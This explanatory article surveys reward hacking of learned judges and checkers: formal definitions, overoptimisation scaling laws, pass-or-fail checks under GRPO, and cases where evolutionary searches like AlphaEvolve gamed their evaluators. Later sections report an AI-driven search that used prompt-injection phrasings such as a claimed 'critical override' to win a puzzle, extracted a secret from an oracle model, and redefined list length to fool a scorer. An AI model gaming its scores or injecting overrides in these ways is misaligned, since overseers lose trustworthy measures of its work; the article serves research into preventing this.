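# Reward hacking of learned judges, and when pass-or-fail checks reduce it

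## What is reward hacking, and what kinds of feedback can a search be given?

Reward hacking happens when an automated search scores well on its feedback signal without achieving what its designers wanted the signal to measure. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward for them, but reward hacking can occur in any process that produces candidates and favours the high-scoring ones. The word "search" here covers all of these processes, whether they pick one answer out of a hundred, breed computer programs over many generations or adjust the weights of a neural network.

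In each case, the designers have a true aim, such as a correct proof or a helpful answer. A computer can seldom measure that aim directly, so the designers give the search a proxy to improve, which is a measurable score that stands in for the aim. Improving the proxy often serves the aim too. Reward hacking happens when a candidate raises the proxy in a way that does nothing for the aim or harms it.

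The usual example of reward hacking comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an agent they had trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people take the goal to be finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the race well enough. Their agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle repeatedly and hit three targets just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, the game counted its points correctly, and on average it scored 20 percent higher than human players. DeepMind (2020) interpreted the targets as a shaping reward, an intermediate reward that makes a task easier to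 learn, and noted that such rewards can change which strategy is best.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea its first formal definition. They compare policies, a policy being a rule for choosing actions. Let J(π) be the true reward that a policy π earns on average, and Ĵ(π) the proxy reward. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

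Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π) and J(π′) < J(π),

so that a move from π to π′ looks like progress and is a loss. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. Suppose that the proxy pays for the attic and the bedroom and ignores the kitchen. No hacking is possible: whenever one set of rooms earns more on the proxy than another, it is worth at least as much to the owner. Now suppose that the proxy pays for the attic alone. Cleaning just the attic earns 1 on the proxy and cleaning the other two rooms earns 0, although the owner values the attic at 1 and the other two at 2. Leaving things out of a score is sometimes harmless, then, and it is hard to tell by looking when it will be. Skalse and colleagues also prove a rather bleak general result: over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random), no proxy is safe in this sense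 unless either it or the true reward is constant.

That result concerns what could happen. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that a proxy can be hackable whether the policy that training produces is beneficial, harmful or catastrophic. The definition is also narrower than ordinary usage. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, notes that an exploit may be present from the start, or may raise the proxy without changing real quality, and most people would call both reward hacking. A proxy can also be numerically wrong without doing damage. If it adds the same constant to every output's true value, it still ranks the outputs correctly, so a search that favours the top of the ranking will favour the right ones.

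### Three kinds of search

Best-of-n selection is the simplest kind of search. A language model writes n answers to a prompt, a scorer rates each one, and the system returns the answer with the highest score. The score affects only which answer is returned. The model does not change, and it could have produced the same answer without a scorer.

An evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates and improves it over many rounds. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, does this with computer programs, and Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, describe the loop:

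1. The user supplies a few simple starting programs and an evaluator, also called a fitness function, which runs a program and gives it a score.
2. The system selects some of the better-scoring programs and hands them to a language model.
3. The language model rewrites them into new variants.
4. The evaluator scores the variants, the higher-scoring ones become parents in their turn, and the loop repeats.

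One of their examples asks for a graph on 50 vertices with as many edges as possible but no triangles or cycles of length four. A suitable score is the number of edges minus a penalty for each forbidden shape. An evolved program can write down a graph directly, but in the mode that Georgiev and colleagues mostly used, each program is a search procedure with a fixed time budget, say 100 seconds, and its score is that of the best object it finds. *EvoMaestro* (2026) distinguishes mutation, in which the language model edits one parent program, from crossover, in which it combines ideas from two or more. The language model reasons about the code before changing it, whereas classical evolutionary algorithms make random changes. The score affects which programs the system stores and builds on, but it doesn't change the language model that writes the variants.

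Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights. The version that matters most for language models at present is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question the current model writes a group of answers, 64 in that paper and 16 in its successor *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). A scorer gives each answer a reward r. The method then computes an advantage for each answer,

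A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group,

and adjusts the weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Two brakes limit each adjustment: a cap on how much credit a single update can take for changing an answer's probability, and a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model.

Suppose that 4 of 16 answers to a prompt are right, and that a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the advantage depends only on how an answer compares with the other answers to the same prompt.

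The same flaw in a scorer can affect all of these searches. If a scorer favors long answers without checking them properly, best-of-n will tend to return long candidates, and reinforcement learning will make the model long-winded. Wahi adds the case of a search that revises a standing prompt, which evolutionary systems can also do. Such a search can add an instruction to elaborate, which then affects every later answer. A bad pick in best-of-n spoils only one answer, but a bad habit in the weights or in a shared prompt carries over to inputs that the scorer never evaluated. How much a stronger search magnifies the flaw depends on how large the scorer's errors are among the outputs that the search can reach.

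### Judges and checkers

A judge is a learned model that scores outputs. A common kind is the reward model. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better one labeled, and train a model to score that answer higher. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe the usual recipe, in which people provide the labels and the training follows the Bradley–Terry model. In that model, the probability that answer a beats answer b is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))), where r is the reward model's score, so the probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Training a language model against such a reward model is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

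The labels can also come from another AI system. For the helpfulness score in *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek used its earlier model DeepSeek-V3 to compare pairs of answers. The model compared each pair four times with the order of the answers shuffled, and DeepSeek averaged the judgments. DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear difference and balanced the lengths of chosen and rejected answers across the data, which left 66,000 pairs. It used shuffling and balancing because a model used as a judge may favour an answer for its position or length, and a reward model trained on those judgments would learn the same preference.

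The other common kind of judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to grade. Developers often give it a rubric, a written list of criteria that it applies one by one. A rubric makes the standard explicit, but as Wahi observes, the verdict still depends on how the model interprets and applies the criteria.

A checker is a program or fixed procedure that tests an output. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists typical ones: symbolic algebra software that compares mathematical answers, proof checkers such as Lean, unit tests that run code, database lookups for factual questions, and the result of a game. Many papers use "verifier" for both checkers and judges. Both can make mistakes. Their false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs they accept, and their false negative rate is the share of right outputs they reject.

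The same search method can be used with different kinds of scorer. *DeepSeekMath* first ran GRPO with a learned reward model, though GRPO is now closely associated with checkers. That reward model had learned from a rule that checked answers, not from people. Similarly, evolutionary search does not require a programmed evaluator. In *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), an evolutionary loop improves prompts, and a judge does part of the scoring.

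### From Goodhart's law to verifiable rewards

The idea behind reward hacking is known as Goodhart's law: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Skalse and colleagues date the economist Charles Goodhart's formulation to 1975. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant later split the law into four mechanisms, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises. The gap between proxy and goal may itself matter (regressional); the relation between them may change at extremes (extremal); the proxy may only accompany the goal, so that changing one does not change the other (causal); or someone may game the proxy on purpose (adversarial). *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) made reward hacking a named research problem for AI, with the example of a cleaning robot that pours bleach down the drain because its reward depends on how much bleach it uses.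 It also warned that a learned reward could be open to hacking if it had absurdly high values in even one direction. RLHF soon made learned rewards ordinary practice for language models. In late 2024, *Tulu 3* introduced the name RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, for a method that replaces the reward model with a function that gives a fixed reward for a verifiably correct answer and nothing otherwise. *DeepSeek-R1* followed within months. DeepSeek did not use neural reward models for its reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit them during large-scale training.

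### Three properties of a score

In typical RLVR, a program computes the reward, the reward takes only two values, and the model cannot alter it. These three features are independent but usually occur together, so when such training resists hacking, it is easy to credit the wrong one.

Learned and programmed scorers make mistakes for different reasons. A learned judge generalises from examples, and nobody can list in advance the inputs on which it generalises badly. A program follows the rules its author wrote, so it makes mistakes where those rules are wrong or incomplete. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* says that RLVR avoids reward-model error, which is true by definition because RLVR has no reward model. The guide also acknowledges that incorrect solutions can still pass the check, and Wang and colleagues add that a check of the final answer does not assess how the model reached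 it.

Graded and pass-or-fail scores differ only in how many values they can take, and both programs and learned judges can return either kind. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) defines verifiable rewards as whole numbers from 0 up to some K. *DeepSeek-R1* used a programmed fraction, the share of words in the target language, to stop the model from mixing Chinese and English in its reasoning. DeepSeek added that fraction to the result of the answer check, so the total reward was graded even though the answer check, its main component, was pass-or-fail. According to Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, many RLVR systems reduce their rewards to 0 and 1 to limit hacking. But restricting a judge to two values does not make its verdict objective. Wahi reports a production case in which an automatic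 prompt revision raised a judge's pass rate for the quality of explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the system's precision at finding actual defects had not changed. Although this is one case and not a controlled experiment, it shows that a pass-or-fail score from a learned model can be as hackable as any other.

The remaining property is whether the search can affect its scorer. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* observed that any reward has to be computed somewhere, in a sensor or a set of transistors, and that an agent with broad enough powers could interfere with it there. A game-playing agent, for example, might tamper with the device that counts the score. Researchers call this reward tampering, and Skalse and colleagues treat it as a special case of reward hacking. A search can also affect its scorer indirectly. In one variant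 of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath*, the reward model keeps training on outputs from the model it scores.

| Learned or programmed | Graded or pass-or-fail | Within the search's reach? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | Graded | No | The helpfulness reward model in *DeepSeek-R1* |
| Learned | Graded | Indirectly | The reward model in *DeepSeekMath* that keeps learning from the search's outputs |
| Learned | Pass-or-fail | No | The judge of explanations in the case from Wahi |
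| Programmed | Graded | No | The count of edges, less penalties, for a graph in Georgiev and colleagues |
| Programmed | Pass-or-fail | No | The comparison of a final answer with the known one in *DeepSeek-R1* |
| Programmed | Pass-or-fail | Yes | Unit tests that a coding agent can rewrite, an exploit listed by Wang and colleagues |

Preventing a search from modifying its scorer stops tampering, but the search can still exploit flaws in the scorer. AlphaEvolve cannot modify its evaluation function, yet *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports evolved programs that got high scores by returning a type of data the function was not written to handle. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) tells users to start by designing an "unhackable evaluator" by hand, which is much harder than making a file read-only. An objective is "externally checkable" when something the search cannot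 alter decides it and a third party could rerun the decision, but this does not guarantee that the scores are correct. A reward model with frozen, published weights would qualify, and anyone who reran it would get the same mistaken scores.

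## Why does stronger search make an imperfect score less reliable?

A search does not return a typical candidate. It returns the one with the highest score, and a candidate can score highly because it is good or because the scorer has overrated it. Write

score = quality + error,

where quality is the candidate's true value and error is whatever the scorer wrongly adds or takes away. The errors may average zero over all candidates. Among the winners they do not, because overrating helps a candidate to win.

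### Selecting for error

Suppose that quality and error are independent and that each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their sum has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The best of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51, so the best of 100 scores averages 2.51 × 1.41, which is about 3.5. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove how much of such a score is quality. For independent normal terms with mean 0,

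expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

When quality and error have equal variances, quality makes up half of the winning score. The winner's quality is therefore about 1.77, and the scorer overrates it by the same amount. A scorer that made no errors would have picked a candidate of quality 2.51. If the errors had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, quality would make up only a fifth of the winning score.

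A stronger search still finds better candidates in this case. The highest-scoring of 10,000 candidates has an average quality of 2.72, up from 1.77 in the weaker search. But the score becomes a less reliable guide to quality, since it now overstates it by an average of 2.72 as well. Gao and colleagues point out that if this were the only effect, quality could never fall as the score rose.

Stronger search can lower quality when the scorer greatly overrates a few candidates. Suppose that 1 candidate in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the scorer and gains 10 points, though it is worth no more than the average candidate. A search of n candidates includes at least one of these exploits with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ, and if it does, an exploit will almost certainly get the highest score.

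| Candidates searched | Winner's average quality, no exploits | Chance of meeting an exploit | Winner's average quality, with exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1% | 1.08 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 10% | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 63% | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | over 99.9% | 0.00 |

Someone who tested this scorer with searches over 10 or 100 candidates would have little reason to distrust it. But a search over 10,000 returns a candidate that is no better than a random pick, even though it scores higher than the smaller searches' results.

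The exploit is a crude example of a heavy-tailed error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies a search that accepts any candidate whose score is above a threshold t. If quality and error are independent and the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality, then as t rises the average quality of the accepted candidates falls back to the average of all candidates. The paper calls this failure to improve average quality "catastrophic Goodhart".

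For example, suppose the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³, and compare a candidate of quality 2 with one of quality 0. To pass a threshold t, the better candidate needs an error above t − 2 and the other needs an error above t, so the better one is (t / (t − 2))³ times as likely to pass. That ratio is 4.6 at a threshold of 5 but only 1.06 at a threshold of 100, where nearly every accepted candidate passes because of a huge error and two points of quality hardly matter. With normally distributed errors, the ratio is already about 4,700 at a threshold of 5 and keeps growing as the threshold rises. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are independent of quality and have tails this light, the average quality of accepted candidates rises without limit as the threshold rises, provided that quality has no upper bound.

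Independence between error and quality matters as much as the tails of the error distribution. In one of their counterexamples, quality is normally distributed and the scorer is exact except for candidates with quality between −1 and 1, where its errors are normally distributed with twice the standard deviation of quality. The errors average zero at every level of quality, and none are heavy-tailed. But only these middling candidates can receive large errors, so they get almost all of the very highest scores, and the gain from the search disappears again.

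### Measuring the decline

In a classic study, Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, measured whether real reward models behave like the mild case or the bad one. Human labels were too expensive for the number of comparisons they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used these labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a GPT-3-family language model against each proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score, which the search did not use.

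To compare searches of different strength they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised model P and the initial model Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)),

where the sum runs over all possible answers x. The KL divergence is zero when the two models are identical, and it grows as P gives more weight to answers that Q would rarely produce. For best-of-n they calculate it as log n − (n − 1)/n. That makes 5.9 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms) for the best of 1,000, and 10 for the best of 60,000. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold score R followed

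R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n,

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

with values of α and β fitted separately for each method. The α term describes the initial gain and the β term the loss that eventually overtakes it. In the first formula the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and is back at its starting level at d = α/β, twice as far out. In the second it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at e times that distance. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000, which is better evidence than a good fit after the fact.

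One of the paper's examples shows this decline. The model was asked what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 answers, the one a small proxy scored highest was a sponge. Among 100, the top-scoring answer was about a tornado, with a much higher proxy score but a gold score below zero. Results for individual questions are noisy, and for this one the gold score recovered when even more answers were sampled, so the clean curves appear only in averages over many questions.

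Gao and colleagues use Manheim and Garrabrant's Goodhart mechanisms to interpret α and β. They attribute the gap between the proxy's slope and α to regressional error, as in the case of two normal terms. They attribute β mostly to extremal error, which occurs when the search moves into regions unlike the proxy's training data, where its scores are less reliable. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Using a larger language model as the searcher made surprisingly little difference. A model with 6 billion parameters started from a better position and gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

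These results come from small models of the GPT-3 era. The gold standard was itself a reward model, so the experiment did not measure any mismatch between the labels and what people want. The paper also expresses doubt that the formulas would hold for models capable of deliberately manipulating the proxy.

Some training methods learn directly from preference pairs, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same decline even with these methods, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted those results with half the error of a quadratic curve.

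Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one: the attainable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and K is the KL divergence that the search may spend. Their theory treats the true rewards of different answers as independent normal draws. M comparisons can cover at most 2M answers, and the best of that many normal draws grows only as the square root of log M. However hard the search pushes, then, it cannot get more out of the proxy than the comparisons put in. Returns to data are also slow: where data is the limit, squaring the number of comparisons raises the ceiling by a factor of only √2. In practical terms, the permitted KL divergence should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data,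 and a search that spends more risks over-optimising.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 80.3% for √M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so the experiment does not clearly distinguish the two logarithmic forms. They selected and reweighted sampled answers rather than training a model against the proxies, and a reward model again supplied the labels.

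Many developers add a KL penalty to keep a model near its starting point. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. It did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence, though they cautioned that this might depend on their settings. Kwa and colleagues show that the penalty can fail completely when scores are heavy-tailed. Suppose that errors exceed x with probability 1/x³. If a model changes only 1 answer in 100,000, so that those answers have errors above a million, its average score rises by more than 10, although the other 99,999 answers are exactly as good as before. The KL divergence is only about 0.0003 nats, so the penalty for this change is tiny.

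This proves that such a policy exists, not that training would find it. Kwa and colleagues also examined two open reward models and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed. An adversarial search for high-scoring strings found none that would raise the average score with little change to the policy, although it covered only a tiny part of the possible strings. But if tails are light and error is independent of quality, quality should not decline, and Gao and colleagues had observed a decline. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and quality are not independent, and that the outputs a proxy overrates most tend to be bad. They also say that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the ones they tested.

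### Scores with a pass mark

Bounding the reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart, and a pass-or-fail score is bounded by construction. It can still mislead, in a way that depends on how hard the task is. Let p be the share of candidates that are right, let f be the checker's false positive rate, and suppose that the checker accepts every right answer. Out of N candidates, pN are right and pass, while (1 − p)N are wrong and f(1 − p)N of those pass too. The share of passes that are right is therefore

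p / (p + (1 − p)f).

If a checker accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are right depends on what fraction of the candidates are right. That share is 99% when half the candidates are right, about 50% when 1% are, and 9% when 0.1% are. It falls because right answers become scarcer while the checker still accepts 1% of wrong ones. For 90% of accepted answers to be right in the last case, the checker could accept only about 1 in 9,000 wrong answers.

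The main advantage of a pass mark is that the formula does not include the number of candidates. All passing candidates get the same score, so the search does not favor an exploit over a right answer. In the earlier example, 1 candidate in 1,000 contained an exploit. If a pass-or-fail checker accepts that exploit but judges everything else correctly, then on a task where half the candidates are right, 99.8% of passes are right, whether the search tries 10 candidates or 10,000. With the graded score, the exploit was nearly certain to win when the search tried 10,000 candidates.

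The advantage disappears on a hard task. If only 1 candidate in 10,000 is right, the exploit is ten times as common as the right answer, and 91% of the passes are exploits. Any false positive that is easier to produce than a solution becomes the easiest way to pass. Turning a graded score into a pass-or-fail check also requires choosing a pass mark. The threshold in Kwa and colleagues' theorem is such a mark, so setting it very high on a score with heavy-tailed errors brings back the original problem.

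All of this assumes that f is fixed, which is reasonable for a search that samples from an unchanging model. But a search that learns from its passes changes the mix of wrong answers, and f can change with it. Suppose that 1% of the candidates are right, and that 1% of the wrong ones contain an exploit that always passes while the rest always fail. At the start, f is 1%. If the search keeps only the passes and produces new candidates of the same kinds, about half of them are right and half are exploits. Every wrong answer is now an exploit, so f has risen to 100%. Further rounds do not help, because right answers and exploits all pass. A false positive rate measured before training may therefore not hold afterwards, because the model gives different wrong answers.

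### How GRPO weights a pass

Reinforcement learning with GRPO adds another effect of difficulty, because the advantage of a passing answer depends on how many others in its group pass. Consider a group of 8 answers in which a share q pass, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The mean reward is q, so a passing answer is 1 − q above the mean. The sample standard deviation, which divides the squared differences by 7 instead of 8, is √(8q(1 − q)/7). Dividing the first quantity by the second gives the advantage of a pass:

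A = √(7(1 − q) / (8q)).

Some implementations divide by the full group size, which removes the factor of 7/8 under the root. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on both this convention and the group size.

| Passes in a group of 8 | Advantage of a passing answer | Advantage of a failing answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.47 | −0.35 |
| 2 | 1.62 | −0.54 |
| 4 | 0.94 | −0.94 |
| 6 | 0.54 | −1.62 |
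| 7 | 0.35 | −2.47 |

When all 8 answers pass or all 8 fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero.

An exploit that passes alone on a hard prompt thus gets more than four times the advantage of one that passes along with five other answers on an easier prompt. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, give the same formula, and in their experiments models exploited the judge only on hard prompts. Difficulty matters even more for an exploit that a judge accepts only some of the time. If the judge accepts it with probability a, and accepts a share q of the model's answers to that prompt overall, its average advantage is approximately

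(a − q) / √(q(1 − q)).

An exploit with a 30% chance of acceptance gains an average of about 0.25 on prompts where 20% of answers pass. On prompts where 65% pass, it loses about 0.73, so training discourages it. Competition from honest answers therefore suppresses a weak exploit only on prompts that the model can already answer fairly often.

The same arithmetic makes a successful exploit hard to remove. As q rises, the advantage of each passing answer shrinks, so the exploit spreads more slowly. Once every answer in a group passes, all the advantages are zero. If such a group contains one correct answer and seven accepted exploits, training on it neither reinforces the correct answer nor discourages the exploits.

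### Why unhackable proxies are rare

It would be better to choose a proxy that no change of policy can raise while lowering the true reward. Skalse and colleagues call such a proxy unhackable.

The proxy that rewarded the cleaning robot for the attic and the bedroom, but not for the kitchen, is unhackable only if the robot has to pick a fixed set of rooms. If the robot can act at random, one possible policy is to clean all three rooms with probability 0.45 and otherwise do nothing, which gives an expected proxy reward of 0.9 and an expected true reward of 1.35. Another policy is to always clean only the attic, which earns 1 on both measures. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward, so the proxy is hackable. Language models choose their words at random, so the random version of the problem is the relevant one for them.

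The proof of the general theorem uses the same trick. Suppose that a proxy and a true reward are unhackable and that neither is constant. Then some policy is best by both measures, and another is worst by both. For any other policy, we can match its true reward by choosing between these two at random with the right probability, and match its proxy reward with a possibly different probability. If the two probabilities differ, a mixture with a probability between them scores higher than that policy on one measure and lower on the other, which contradicts unhackability. The two probabilities must therefore be equal for every policy, so the proxy and the true reward rank all policies in the same order.

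Skalse and colleagues extend the result to policies that cannot make one random choice at the start and stick to it, using the fact that expected reward is linear in how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. The result still holds when the policies are limited to those that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy, or to those that are almost deterministic. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. It also needs a continuous range of policies, because any finite set of policies that differ in their behaviour has some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward, as with the robot restricted to fixed sets of rooms.

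The authors concede that their definition is arguably too strict, because the theorem concerns what could happen rather than what a search is likely to do. A search might never find a policy with a low proxy reward and a high true reward. For example, an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change on the way. They conclude that in practice the protection has to come from limiting the set of policies or the amount of optimisation.

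*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to that practice. It requires a proxy to correlate with the true reward on the situations and actions produced by a base policy, such as the model before training. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states the definition, such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy. A search can therefore lose most of the true reward it had gained without the proxy counting as hackable, because the comparison is with the base policy, not with the best policy found along the way.

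## How do evolutionary searches exploit their evaluators?

Evolutionary searches exploited their evaluators long before language models took part in them. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects anecdotes from researchers in evolutionary computation and artificial life. In one of the best known, Karl Sims wanted simulated creatures to evolve ways of moving across the ground, and he scored them on speed. The search produced tall, rigid creatures that gained speed by falling over, instead of creatures with legs. In a later experiment on jumping, the score was at first the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached, so very tall creatures did well without leaving the ground. The experimenter then scored the height reached by whichever block had started lowest, and the search produced a pole-like creature that somersaulted to swing its lower end into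 the air. In another case, a search was used to repair a sorting program, and the tests checked that the numbers in the output were in order. The search found a repair that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list counts as sorted.

The collection separates misspecified fitness functions like these from "unintended debugging", in which a search exploits a previously unknown bug in the software or hardware. Once someone has found a bug in a simulator, it is usually clear what the simulator should do instead. A fitness function can be harder to repair, because the second attempt at a score can be as easy to exploit as the first, as the jumping experiment shows.

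### When a language model writes the mutations

The random changes of classical evolutionary algorithms seldom produce an exploit that needs several coordinated edits. AlphaEvolve instead uses a language model, which receives the parent program, the results of earlier programs and any advice from the user before it writes new code. Georgiev and colleagues compare AlphaEvolve with its predecessor FunSearch, which evolved a single function of up to 20 lines and used millions of samples from a language model. AlphaEvolve can rewrite files of several hundred lines and needs only thousands of samples, so a single mutation can introduce a complete new idea, which may be an exploit.

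Bäuerle and colleagues think this is why AlphaEvolve's reward hacks can be so ingenious. One mathematician told them of a program that had defined its own type of list and changed what "length" meant for it. In Python, which these experiments used, measuring an object's length runs the length method defined by the object's class. The candidate program therefore supplied part of the measurement without changing the evaluator's code. Copying the output into an ordinary list before measuring it would close this loophole, but someone would have to anticipate it first.

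*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) offers something closer to a measurement than that one user's recollection. Its system, Vesper, replaces single calls to a language model with coding agents, which can read files, run tests and correct their own mistakes before they submit a program. The task was to place 26 circles in a unit square without overlaps and maximize the sum of their radii. No valid answer can score above √(26/π), or about 2.88, because the circles' total area is at most 1 and, for a given total area, the sum of the radii is largest when all the circles are equal.

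With no protection against hacks, searches using gpt-5.2-codex reported scores above 10 billion. Searches using the smaller gpt-5.1-codex-mini never scored above 2.636. A second agent inspected the programs and flagged between 8% and 17% of those from the stronger model and none from the weaker one. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models produce more hacks, but they tested only two models on one task, with two runs per setting, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

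### Fooling a language model inside the evaluator

The clearest record of a search discovering an exploit step by step comes from a logic puzzle. Georgiev and colleagues invented it, in the style of the logician Raymond Smullyan, to see what would happen if evolved programs could call language models. Three guards stand in front of three doors. One is an angel, who always tells the truth, one is a devil, who always lies, and one is a gatekeeper, who answers truthfully only if the question is about the prize behind Door A. The doors hide $0, $100 and $110. The player may ask two yes-or-no questions before opening a door.

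The guards and the prizes can each be arranged in 6 ways, so the evaluator tried each program on all 36 combinations. In each one, three copies of a language model played the guards. The evaluator told them where the prizes were and which rules they had to follow, then passed on the program's questions. A program's score was its average winnings. Every evaluation took 72 calls, so the researchers used cheap models.

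Opening a door at random wins $70 on average. The search started below that and soon found a strategy that is perfect in theory. It asks the guard, "Would you say 'yes' if I asked you whether Door A hides the $110 prize?" If the prize is there, a truthful guard says "yes". A liar would answer the direct question with "no", but must lie about that answer too, and so also says "yes". If the guard says "no", asking the same kind of question about Door B determines where the prize is.

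This strategy should have won $110 every time. It scored $83, because the cheap models could not reliably follow the nested question. The mutating model's own notes identified the guards as the bottleneck, and the questions then changed as follows:

| What the question did | Average winnings |
|---|---|
| Asked the nested question | $83 |
| Reworded it | $93 |
| Told the guard to listen carefully and spelled the question out | $94 |
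| Dropped the nesting and asked for an "objective fact-check" | $96 |
| Asked the guard to answer as if it were the angel | $98 |
| Claimed that a system error required the guard to act as an angel | $103 |
| Claimed that a critical override had suspended the guard's personality | $110 |

The first rewordings were legitimate attempts to make the puzzle easier to understand. Later ones used prompt injection, which is inserting text that overrides a language model's instructions. The model that generated the rewordings had explicitly proposed this, writing that "we attack the framework of the simulation itself".

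The final score of $110 is what the perfect strategy should have received, so nobody could have spotted the hack from the score alone. But the winning program is a worse solution to the puzzle than the one it replaced. Its last question asks directly whether the prize is behind Door B, and if the guards kept to their rules, the devil and the gatekeeper would both answer falsely. The problem began with a false negative, when the evaluator scored a correct strategy $27 too low, and the search then closed that gap by cheating. This was a single experiment on a puzzle that the researchers themselves did not think was a good one, but it suggests that rejecting good answers can push a search towards exploits as well as slow it down.

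A second experiment went wrong in a similar way. Programs had to identify a hidden mathematical function, earning 1,000 units for each correct guess. They could pay 1 unit to evaluate the function at a point, or 10 to ask an "oracle" a simple question. The oracle was a cheap language model that had been given the function and instructed never to reveal it. Early programs asked sensible questions, such as whether the function was periodic. Later ones found wordings that made the oracle quote the function, and the best programs were those that got it to do so fastest. The researchers then allowed the oracle to answer only "yes" or "no", and treated any other reply as "yes". That seemed to work better, although the model still gave many wrong answers and the researchers report no figures for the improvement.

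In both experiments, a fixed program added up the score from inputs supplied by a language model. The language model was the weak point, so an evaluator that looks like a programmatic checker can still depend on a learned judge.

### Checks that leave something out

Most of the other known exploits need no persuasion. The evaluator tests some of what its author wanted, and the search drops the rest.

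Georgiev and colleagues mention evaluators that test a condition only at selected points when it should hold everywhere. Suppose a function must never be negative, and the evaluator tests it at every multiple of 0.1. The function (x − 0.3)(x − 0.4) passes because it is zero at 0.3 and 0.4 and positive at all the other test points, yet it is negative everywhere between 0.3 and 0.4. A finer grid narrows such gaps but does not remove them. It is safer to verify the final object rigorously. The researchers did this for a three-dimensional version of the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest shape that can get through a bending corridor. They estimated the volume of AlphaEvolve's best shape at 1.84 and could guarantee at least 1.81. For one result on Kakeya sets, a problem in geometry, they produced a machine-checked proof.

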